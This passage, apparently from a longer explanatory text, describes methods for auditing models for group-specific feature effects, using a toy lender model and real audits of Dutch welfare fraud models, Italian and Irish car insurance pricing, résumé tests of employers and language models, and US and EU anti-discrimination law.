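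In the COMPAS data, Ajarra and Basu found larger disparities for non-white people with several earlier arrests. In the student data, disparities between the sexes were larger for students who had failed classes or went out a lot. The researchers also tested a version of the audit that repeats its questions with similar people, in case the model's owner gives false answers to hide a disparity. When they simulated an owner who could falsify answers with a probability of up to 40%, the error in the estimated group gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

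Ajarra and Basu warn against reading the probes as causal effects or ordinary measures of feature importance. Two people who both have several earlier arrests may still differ in age, employment and any other feature the model uses, and any of these could cause the difference in decisions.

Pairs with different values are even easier to misread. If the lender used a slope of 0.10 for everyone, it would approve a borrower from group A with one late payment and refuse a borrower from group B with two. The probe for this combination would be 1, although the lender applies the same rule to both. An auditor should look at pairs with equal values to find out whether a feature works differently in the two groups.

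### Comparing the methods on the loan example

The table compares the lender's original model with one that has the same slope for everyone. Both models use the same borrower histories and the same refusal cutoff of 0.30.

| | Slopes of 0.05 and 0.15 | Slope of 0.10 in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average predicted risk | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Oaxaca–Blinder: histories | 0.05 or 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Oaxaca–Blinder: slopes | 0.20 or 0.10 | 0 |
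| Fairness partial dependence: gap in refusals if everyone has the same number of late payments | None at zero or one, 100 points at two or three | None at any number |
| Fairness-aware ALE for predicted risk | Rises by 0.10 per late payment | Flat |
| Best possible AUC from SHAP values | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bias probe for pairs with equal histories | 0 at zero or one late payment, 1 at two or three | 0 at any number |

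Fairness partial dependence and the bias probe agree here because the model uses only late payments and group membership. With more features they could differ, because fairness partial dependence changes the feature's value for everyone, while the probe selects people who already have that value. For example, if borrowers with three late payments also tend to have low incomes, the probe at three late payments describes how the model treats people with low incomes.

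Only the classifier flags a possible problem with the second model, and that problem lies in the borrowers' histories. Fairness-aware ALE and the probes for equal histories correctly show no difference in how the model treats late payments. But an auditor who used only those two methods could overlook the remaining gap of 0.10, which deserves attention if the histories are badly recorded or result from past discrimination.

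An auditor can use the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to predict what a change to the model would do, and the proposed change then determines the reference. Giving group B the slope of group A would remove 0.20 of the original gap and leave 0.05. Giving group A the steeper slope of group B would remove only 0.10, by making group A's predictions worse without improving anyone else's.

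## Audits of welfare, insurance and hiring systems

The slopes in real systems are rarely as easy to read as the lender's, and what auditors can test depends on their access. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained a complete model and could change its inputs one at a time. In Amsterdam, they received the model but only summary counts of what happened to real applicants. Researchers who study insurers or hiring tools usually have neither the model nor its data, so they submit applications for fictitious people and record the responses.

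### Rotterdam's fraud-risk model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some investigations included home visits, and small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the model in 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the investigation's method in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

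After nearly two years of records requests and negotiations, the journalists had obtained the city's source code, list of inputs, performance tests and, finally, the trained model. They could therefore run the model themselves, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each input instead. The files behind the charts turned out to contain the real records, without names or the results of the fraud investigations.

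The model was a gradient boosting machine with 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no questions. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. A tree that combines several features can give one feature a different effect for different people.

Braun and colleagues made two comparisons for each input. For gender, they first compared the scores of the actual men and women in the records. Then they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The average score in each copy is a point on the partial dependence curve for gender, and each person's two scores are points on that person's ICE curve. Some inputs had to change together, since a person recorded as childless can't have two children. The journalists found more than 130 such rules.

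| Trait | Comparing actual people | Changing only the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman: difference in average score | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |
| Being a parent: presence in the high-risk group relative to an even share | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement: chance of a high-risk score | Almost 2 times | Over 1.5 times |

Most of the excess among parents came from other traits that often go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For women, other traits hid part of the penalty. The journalists repeated the test on an artificial copy of the records, in which men were slightly more likely than women to get a high-risk score. Changing only gender from male to female still raised scores, so comparing the men and women in those records gave the wrong direction for the effect of gender.

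When only gender changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. Poor Dutch had a larger effect, making a high-risk score 2.22 times as likely when all the measures of proficiency were changed together. Age had the largest effect of any single input and could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. But the model's training data contained only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, so its scores for that age group were based on little evidence.

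The journalists also checked whether the gender penalty depended on having children. It was 0.022 for people without children and 0.018 for people with children. The interaction is therefore only −0.004, and mothers had the highest average score of the four groups because the two effects added up. The interaction would also be small in log-odds, because scores near 0.5 change almost in proportion to the log-odds. These are averages over everybody in the records, so the penalty could still vary a lot from person to person. The spread of the ICE curves would show how much.

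Braun and colleagues then combined traits into typical profiles. Mothers with financial difficulties were almost three times as likely to get a high-risk score as men with the opposite traits. A migrant mother with poor Dutch was more than five times as likely to get one as a single Dutch man. This does not show that the traits reinforce each other. If speaking poor Dutch multiplied everybody's chance by 2.22, combining it with a ratio of almost three would give more than six even if the traits did not reinforce each other. Some of the altered records describe unusual people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, so the model's scores for them may mean little.

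Without the results of the fraud investigations, the journalists could not test whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. The training data would have been unreliable evidence too. About half of the people in it had a recorded violation, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Some were included because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues point out that if tips uncovered more fraud than the campaigns did, and more women were included because of tips, the model would learn to associate women with fraud. In the city's own tests, the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud.

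Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times and had come to see the language measures as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city had already stopped using the model in 2021. According to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had warned of biased results and found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

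### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Caseworkers had done this until then. Lighthouse Reports analysed the model, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes its history.

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model of the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It had 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

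The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the results, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows how the first version treated people with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
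| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests one against Dutch applicants. The directions differ because the two groups had different shares of applicants with nothing to investigate. Dividing the second row by the third gives these shares, which are about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. With such different rates, an imperfect model cannot equalise all four measures. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

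To reduce the gap, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases with serious errors, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases without serious errors, it did the reverse. In the usual form of this technique, a case from group $g$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Suppose half of the past cases are non-Western, and investigators found serious errors in 60% of these and in 40% of the Western cases. A non-Western case with errors gets a weight of 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, and a Western one gets 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. The two weights are swapped for cases without errors. The weighted error rate is then 50% in both groups, so a feature no longer helps predict errors merely because it is more common in one group. The weights do not correct for a feature that predicts errors more reliably in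 one group than in the other.

The reweighted model passed the city's test, and the city tried it on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. The next table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
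| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the model also flagged more applications than the city had hoped, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing the right ones. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal hard to explain. The model was the same in the last two rows, so the reversal must be due to the new applicants, the investigators' judgements or chance. If half of the pilot's applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a gap of 22% between women and men would arise by chance about one time in ten. If it wrongly flagged 25% instead, such a gap would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

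The city could have investigated the reversal feature by feature. Because the model is additive, the gap between two groups' average scores on the log-odds scale splits exactly into one part per feature or feature pair, as it does with SHAP values. Comparing these parts between the earlier applications and the pilot would have shown which features changed the gap. Lighthouse Reports could not do this analysis because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Instead, Lighthouse received counts of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic characteristics. The counts showed that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged and that reweighting had widened this gap, but not which feature was responsible. The city replied that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

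Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for combined groups such as migrant women. But the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In November 2023, the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, even though the city's own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

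Comparing error rates by group also requires data on group membership, which many agencies lack. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tests a method that searches for disadvantaged subgroups without such data. The paper examines a simple set of rules that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks. These rules contributed to indirect discrimination.

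### Car insurance in Italy

Because insurers keep their pricing models secret, Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, used publicly available quotes from a popular comparison website to test whether companies price by gender or birthplace. EU law forbids insurers from pricing by gender, and the Italian regulator had asked them to disregard country of birth.

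The audit used a *full factorial design*, which tests every combination of the chosen values. Varying gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, yearly mileage and claims history gave 2,160 valid driver profiles. For each combination of the last five details, the researchers ran twelve queries in random order, one for each pairing of gender and birthplace. In part of the sample, they repeated the first query at the end to measure how much prices fluctuated on their own. They collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies in July 2020.

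The effect of birthplace for a given driver is then a simple difference between two quotes:

$$\delta_i = f(\text{Ghana},\, x_i) - f(\text{Milan},\, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for all the other details. As with ICE curves, if these differences vary more than ordinary price fluctuations would explain, the effect depends on the other details.

*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries, six companies and additional details such as education and marital status. The table gives the median difference in the average of the five cheapest quotes, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

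| Comparison | Fabris and colleagues, 2020 | Rondina and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | €53 (−50 to 331) | €113 (−199 to 382) |
| Born in Rome instead of Milan | €7 (−202 to 240) | €2 (0 to 9) |
| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | €84 (−48 to 521) | – |
| Born in Morocco instead of Milan | – | €252 (−178 to 1,187) |
| Woman instead of man | €0 (−173 to 187) | €0 (−61 to 128) |
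| Two identical queries | €0 (−6 to 11) | €0 (0 to 0) |

The effect of a foreign birthplace on the price varied far more between drivers than the price varied between identical queries. Part of this variation could come from surcharges set as a percentage of the premium. A surcharge of 10% adds €50 to a premium of €500 and €200 to one of €2,000. An auditor would have to compare the logarithms of the prices to rule this out, and neither team published such a comparison or a formal test for interactions.

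The results for gender do not have this problem, because a fixed percentage cannot raise the price for some women and lower it for others. An average would have hidden these differences. They came partly from which companies appeared on the results page, not only from the companies' formulas. Fabris and colleagues looked at the 5% of pairs in which the woman's cheapest quote exceeded the man's by the most. In 84% of these, the company with the man's cheapest quote did not appear on the woman's results page.

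Fabris and colleagues therefore also collected quotes directly from one company's website. There, the price difference between women and men ranged only from €0 to €14. For drivers born in Ghana, the median surcharge was €213 and the range was €0 to €1,116, so the company's surcharge varied greatly with the other details. The figures were the same for drivers born in Laos. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, too few for any company to estimate their accident risk, so the company probably used a broader category such as birth outside the EU. It could not have been using birthplace as a sign that someone had learned to drive abroad, because the website also asked for the year of arrival in Italy, and the invented drivers had arrived before getting their licences.

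Four of the nine companies did not appear to use gender or birthplace, which makes it harder for the others to argue that they need to. Riskier drivers also received fewer quotes, with 18-year-olds averaging 7.1 and 32-year-olds averaging 9.8.

Rondina and colleagues left out 18-year-olds and some other profiles, so their results are not a clean measure of change over time. They also found that drivers without a school or university qualification paid a median of €99 more than otherwise identical drivers with a master's degree. Education could stand in for something the form does not ask about, such as income. They suggest that it may stand in for age, but this is unlikely because both drivers in each pair were the same age and the insurers knew it.

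AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* reports that the insurer Linear stopped using nationality-related factors after a court decree in Bologna in 2018. Other companies promised to change, but AlgorithmWatch still found evidence of the practice.

### Penalty points in Ireland

An Irish audit gives a clearer example of a feature that counts for more in some groups. *Pricing risk* (Byrne, 2024) analysed nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers for invented drivers in 20 places. Men and women received similar quotes. Claims, penalty points for traffic offences and the lack of a no-claims bonus raised the price more in places where insurance was already expensive. These places tended to have more crime, poverty and ethnic diversity.

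Irish Tech News gives some of the average prices:

| Change to the driver's profile | Place | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty points | Dublin 17 | €792 | €1,642 | 107% |
| Penalty points | Mallow, County Cork | €560 | €941 | 68% |
| Job in retail | Balbriggan, County Dublin | €555 | €747 | 35% |
| Job in retail | Glenageary, County Dublin | €512 | €540 | 5% |

The increases differ in percentages as well as in euros, so a uniform percentage surcharge cannot explain them. The places in the table may be extreme examples, and comparing two places gives little evidence of the typical difference across all 20. Byrne also notes that the method shows what happens to prices but not why. Higher rates of car crime could justify a higher starting price in an area, but they would not obviously explain why the same penalty points double the price in one place and add two thirds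 in another, unless drivers with points are more likely to make a claim where the price doubles.

Drivers with traditionally Irish names and drivers with other names received the same quotes. An auditor who changed only the name would therefore have missed that people in more diverse areas paid more for the same driving record.

### Testing whether qualifications count equally

Hiring research has used invented applicants for much longer. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They assigned White-sounding or Black-sounding names at random. They also varied the quality of the résumés, giving the better ones, for example, more work experience, fewer gaps and additional certificates. They then recorded whether the employer called or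 wrote back to invite the applicant for an interview.

| | Weaker résumé | Stronger résumé | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 8.5% | 10.8% | 2.3 points |
| Black-sounding name | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.5 points |

Résumés with White-sounding names received a response 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with Black-sounding names. A stronger résumé appeared to help applicants with White-sounding names more, whether measured in percentage points, ratios or log-odds. But the evidence for this interaction is much weaker than for the overall gap. The gains in response rate differ by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.6 if the résumés are treated as independent. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. An 80% chance of detecting it would have required around 29,000 résumés.

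The same design works for a language model that reads résumés. Its input is text, with no columns for race or experience, so an auditor cannot draw a PD curve by changing a number in a table. The auditor can instead write the résumés and change the name and the qualifications separately. As with the lender's two slopes, four predictions give the interaction, which is the gain from a stronger résumé under a Black-sounding name minus the gain under a White-sounding one. The auditor averages this difference over many names, résumés and job postings. An employer would become suspicious of four nearly identical applicants, but a language model can score all four versions separately, so differences between jobs and between résumés cancel out and the estimate becomes much more precise.

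A name can suggest social class, age or religion as well as race, so the auditor needs many names for each group. Adding a qualification also makes the résumé longer, which might itself affect the score. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should repeat some queries unchanged, as the Italian researchers did.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audits LLMs with 24,024 pairs of applicants, four for each of 6,006 real job postings. The two applicants in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender and differ only in name, so the basic design measures the effect of the name. Some of the names come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists. The audit is about ten times the size of their 2004 experiment, so chance errors should be less than a third as large, and exact pairing should reduce them further. To study qualifications, an analyst would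 have to compare the name effect between pairs with stronger and weaker profiles. An extension crosses race with gender, so it can show whether the gender effect differs between Black and White applicants.

*Bias in the Tails* (2026) covers eight combinations of race and gender, with 40 first names for each. Within each racial group, men and women get the same surname, so a difference between them can only come from the first name. The study focuses on the summaries a language model writes about applicants. If the model describes the same career more favourably under one name, a recruiter or second model that reads only the summary will judge the applicants differently, even if they ignore names.

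*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) comes closest to testing names together with qualifications. It compares each named résumé with an identical one that has no name, and it includes both underqualified and well-qualified applicants. The results conflict between models:

- Gemini-fast gave the underqualified résumé a lower rating when it carried a male or a female name. It also rated this résumé lower with Black, Hispanic and White names alike.
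- Claude-fast gave the well-qualified résumé a higher rating with either a male or a female name.
- DeepSeek-fast raised its rating of the well-qualified résumé only for female names.

None of these patterns matches the 2004 finding that White-sounding applicants gained more from a good résumé. They also don't show that names generally hurt weak applicants and help strong ones, because the penalty and the reward come from different models. The underqualified résumé was also for a fraud-related job and the well-qualified one for a human resources job, so the type of work could explain the difference. A better test would give the same model a weak and a strong résumé for the same job and try every name on both.

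An auditor should also check that the model responds to qualifications at all. A model that gives every applicant the same score has no name effect and no interaction, but an employer could not use it to choose between applicants.

### Outcome comparisons and feature tests

The table compares what each audit could learn from outcomes alone with what it learned by changing individual features.

| System | Comparing outcomes | Changing or separating features |
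|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Parents stood out much more than women | Parenthood itself had a small effect, and other traits hid about half of the penalty for women |
| Amsterdam | The bias reversed between the test and the pilot | The published analyses did not do this, so the responsible features are unknown |
| Italy | Men and women paid about the same on average | Gender changed the price for many drivers, in both directions |
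| Ireland | Insurance cost more in poorer and more diverse areas | Penalty points also raised the price by a larger percentage in some of them |
| Employers, 2004 | Black-sounding names got fewer responses | Better qualifications may have helped these applicants less, but the evidence is weak |
| Language models, 2025 | Comparing racial groups with each other could miss a penalty that affects them all | Removing the name revealed that Gemini-fast penalised all three groups on one résumé |

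## From a suspicious effect to an audit finding and a remedy

The researchers who collected insurance quotes could show that a driver's birthplace changed the price, but without the companies' files they could not find out why or test a fairer model. An auditor with access to a lender's model and records can do both. The lender's original model has slopes of 0.05 in group A and 0.15 in group B. Applying it with a refusal cutoff of 0.30 to the borrower histories used to decompose the group gap, the lender would refuse nobody in group A and 70% of group B.

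### The order of an audit

1. Before looking at any plot, the auditor writes down what effect each feature should have in each group, and how large a difference would matter.
2. The auditor obtains the model, the applicants' records and their group membership.
3. The auditor estimates the feature's effect in each group, on the scale that matters for the decision.
4. A significance test shows whether chance could explain the difference.
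5. The auditor compares predictions with recorded outcomes in each group, at each value of the feature.
6. The auditor looks for the cause in the feature, the recorded outcomes, past treatment or selection, or a real difference between the groups.
7. The lender chooses a remedy that fits the cause.
8. The auditor measures everything again, preferably on new applicants.

The first step is to write down the expected effect before seeing the results, because people can explain almost any pattern afterward. If late payments count for more in group B, somebody will suggest penalty fees as the reason, or unreliable records if they count for less. Zink and colleagues, for example, had reason from earlier research to expect that family history would predict cancer less well in Black patients.

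Comparing predictions with outcomes shows whether a fault lies in the model or in the records. For borrowers with two late payments, the lender's model predicts a risk of 0.20 in group A and 0.40 in group B. If 20% of these borrowers in group A and 40% in group B defaulted, the model has learned the records correctly, and any fault lies in the records or in how the lender treated these borrowers. If 30% defaulted in both groups, the model is wrong. If the model were right, a default rate of 30% or less among 200 such borrowers in group B would occur by chance only about one time in 400.

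Hurlin and colleagues propose a shorter sequence for credit scoring: test whether decisions differ between groups, find the features responsible, and neutralize one of them by giving every applicant the same value for it. This suits bank teams that check models, because they usually have to work with the model as it is. But an audit that starts by comparing decisions would miss the version of the lender's model that has unequal slopes but refuses half of each group.

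### Missing or inferred group membership

Many lenders do not know their applicants' race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the rules on credit discrimination, limits the collection of some protected information. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* also describes a May 2026 rule that removed prices, reasons for denial and detailed race and ethnicity categories from the data lenders must report on small-business loans.

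An auditor without group labels can still find that a feature's effect varies between districts or age bands, but cannot tell which protected group is disadvantaged. A common substitute for these labels is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race and ethnicity from their surname and address. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study of credit models by Stanford University and the research organisation FinRegLab, used this method.

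Errors in the inferred labels mix the groups and usually make them look more alike. Let $a$ be the share of people assigned to group A who belong to group B, and $b$ the share of people assigned to group B who belong to group A. If the errors are unrelated to the slopes and to people's histories, then

$$\text{measured difference} = (1-a-b)\,(\beta_B-\beta_A)$$

With $a = b = 0.2$, the lender's slopes would appear to be 0.07 and 0.13 instead of 0.05 and 0.15. The difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06, and the number of borrowers needed to detect it rises from about 1,550 to about 4,300. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the estimated difference by dividing it by 0.6.

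The correction fails if the errors in the inferred labels are related to what the model does. In the version of the lender's model that uses district instead of group, the average slopes of the two groups differ by 0.064, while the slopes of the two districts differ by 0.08. An auditor who infers group from district alone would measure a difference of 0.08. The inferred labels now exaggerate the disparity because they are based on the same feature that determines each person's slope.

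Auditors sometimes have only some of the demographic labels. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits on US census data in which the auditor recommended either an unadjusted model or one of four remedies. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with complete labels but a different random seed and sample of records changed it in 53.8%.

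The recommendation changed most often, in 60.2% of cases, when all the labels were hidden. Two of the remedies then had no groups to work with and produced the same model as no remedy. Counting these identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar hid the demographic labels only from the remedies and used all of them to measure the disparities, so this experiment does not show that an audit can do without demographic data. A real auditor would lack the labels for both purposes, and would have a further problem if the people who withheld their race differed from those who gave it.

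### What the law makes of a group-specific effect

US law distinguishes direct discrimination (*disparate treatment*) from indirect discrimination (*disparate impact*). Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The ban on it generally rules out using race or gender in a credit model, as Blattner and colleagues explain. If the groups were racial, the lender's original model would probably violate this ban, because it uses the group column and applies a different slope to each group. If the slopes differed only through a proxy such as district, the auditor would need more evidence.

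Disparate impact, the doctrine the Supreme Court applied in *Griggs*, covers practices that look neutral. The argument has three stages:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice harms a protected group disproportionately, for example through lower approval rates.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would reasonably meet that need with less harm.

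The first stage depends on outcomes, so a difference in slopes is not enough. The difference becomes useful when the lender has to justify the feature. If late payments predicted default in group A but not in group B, the lender would have a weaker reason to use them for group B. A model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap in outcomes would help the plaintiff at the last stage.

Whether anyone can bring such a claim in lending is now in dispute. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published in April and in force since July 21, says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize claims of disparate impact. The agency argues that the act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other laws. Regulators had taken the opposite view since 1977, relying on a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could consider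 the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

Enforcement had already changed. A 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, removed disparate impact from its guidance, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

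These decisions bind agencies more than courts. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that no federal appeals court has definitively ruled out disparate impact under the credit act, and that state laws and private lawsuits can still create liability. The Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact claims under housing law, which covers mortgages, and employment law. The executive order affects how federal agencies enforce employment law, but it does not overturn *Griggs*.

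The credit rule also faces lawsuits. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), describes a case in Washington that seeks to annul the rule. The NCLC represents two organisations that sued in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools for employment decisions. According to Tomar, a published audit must include *impact ratios* by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, along with the number of people whose category is unknown and the source of the data. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under federal guidelines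 from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

The lender's original model approves everyone in group A and 30% of group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.30. The version that refuses half of each group has a ratio of 1, so an audit based only on selection rates would find nothing wrong with it.

Hurlin and colleagues note that the EU's AI regulation classifies credit-scoring systems as high-risk because they may perpetuate historical discrimination. The classification applies to the type of system, so it does not show whether a particular model discriminates. The EU's ban on pricing insurance by gender concerns treatment, so a quote that changes when only the driver's gender changes is direct evidence of a breach.

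| Rule | What matters | Value of a group-specific effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Treatment, and the reason for it | Strong if the model uses the protected attribute, otherwise a lead |
| Disparate impact | Outcomes first, then reasons and alternatives | Helps to judge whether a feature is justified |
| US credit law as the CFPB now applies it | Intentional different treatment | Weak without evidence of intent |
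| Local Law 144 | Selection rates | None |
| EU ban on insurance pricing by gender | Treatment | Strong |

### Comparing remedies on the loan example

The next table shows what several changes to the lender's model would do if the recorded defaults are correct and the groups are the same size. The last column gives the mean squared difference between predicted risk and actual default. In the final row, as in the earlier example, the slope depends on savings, which 90% of group A and 10% of group B have.

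| Change | Refused, group A | Refused, group B | Gap in average predicted risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.171 |
| Remove late payments | 0% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.184 |
| Remove group membership | 30% | 70% | 0.13 | 0.178 |
| Keep both, but forbid the interaction | 10% | 90% | 0.25 | 0.174 |
| Forbid the interaction, then give everyone the average group term | 30% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.179 |
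| Replace group membership with savings | 3% | 63% | 0.25 | 0.166 |

Removing late payments from the model makes matters worse for group B, because the model then predicts risk from group membership alone. Removing group membership nearly halves the gap in average predicted risk but helps no borrower in group B. It narrows the gap in refusals only because the lender now refuses 30% of group A, whose true risk is below the cutoff.

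Forbidding the interaction prevents the model from giving group B a steeper slope, so the model gives the group a higher starting point instead. The predicted risk for group B borrowers with one late payment rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and the lender now refuses them too.

The fifth row uses a method by Pope and Sydnor that Hurlin and colleagues describe. The analyst includes the protected attribute when fitting the model, so that the other features do not act as proxies for it, and then leaves it out when making predictions. In this example, the method removes the part of the gap that comes from the group term, but its predictions are the least accurate of any model that still uses late payments.

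Adding a group term to a model that has only late payments (the table's third and fourth rows) makes the predictions more accurate but raises refusals in group B from 70% to 90%. In the cancer study, by contrast, adding race brought more Black participants into the high-risk half, where they could receive screening. Greater accuracy helps a group with a higher true risk if a high score leads to care, but can hurt it if a high score leads to refusal.

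Only better data on savings reduce both the error and the number of refusals in group B, because they let the lender recognize borrowers in that group who have savings and would probably repay. The gap in average predicted risk stays at 0.25 because the groups differ in savings. But collecting the data costs money, and applicants may object to giving more information.

The comparison changes if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose a late payment really adds 0.05 to the risk in both groups, but a collection agency records defaults too readily for borrowers in group B with earlier late payments. With corrected labels, the lender would refuse nobody, and the gap in average predicted risk would fall to 0.05. None of the changes in the table would achieve this, so the auditor has to look for the cause before anyone chooses a remedy. Correcting labels requires a better record of the outcome,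 such as the diagnoses and laboratory tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

Another possibility is to look for a different model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap. FinRegLab and Stanford compared this approach with removing features.

### Whether explanation tools find the causes of a gap

Blattner and colleagues used credit-bureau records of about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They built four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, a large one and a set of boosted trees. The models used up to 652 features, but not race, to predict serious payment problems within two years. Seven companies applied their explanation tools to these models, and some also built models of their own. The researchers added several free tools, including SHAP.

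All the models produced sizeable gaps. At a cutoff meant to limit defaults among approved applicants to 5%, the approval rate of Black and Hispanic applicants was mostly about 0.7 times that of White applicants. Each tool had to identify the ten features that contributed most to such gaps.

To test the answers, the researchers reweighted the applicants so that a named feature had the same distribution in both groups, then measured the gap in approval rates again. They repeated this with randomly chosen features for comparison. The table shows how often each type of tool did better than chance at closing the gap.

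| How the tool chose features | Tools | One feature equalized | Three features equalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP importance and correlation with race | 6 | 98% | 83% |
| Another measure of importance and correlation with race | 2 | 88% | 94% |
| No measure of importance | 3 | 19% | 38% |

Tools that considered both a feature's importance to the model and its correlation with race usually found relevant features. In the boosted-tree model, equalizing the three top features raised the ratio of approval rates by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.10 for random features. The best tools often agreed on at least five of the ten features, and grouping related features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, removed much of their disagreement.

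Reweighting to equalize a feature also changes everything correlated with it. If the researchers equalize the number of bankruptcies, for example, the groups also become more alike in past defaults. In a second test, the researchers changed only the ten named features, in the direction that should have helped minority applicants. The ratio of approval rates improved from 0.57 to 0.84 for logistic regression but worsened from 0.63 to 0.51 for boosted trees, where only 4% of the answers improved it.

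Blattner and colleagues note that feature effects in a complex model can be heterogeneous, so the same change in a feature can lower the predicted risk for some minority applicants and raise it for others. No single direction of change then helps everyone. Curves for each subgroup could reveal this, but the tools had to provide lists of features. A feature can also rank high on such a list because it is important and more common in one group, even if its effect is the same in both.

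### Whether acting on the findings helps

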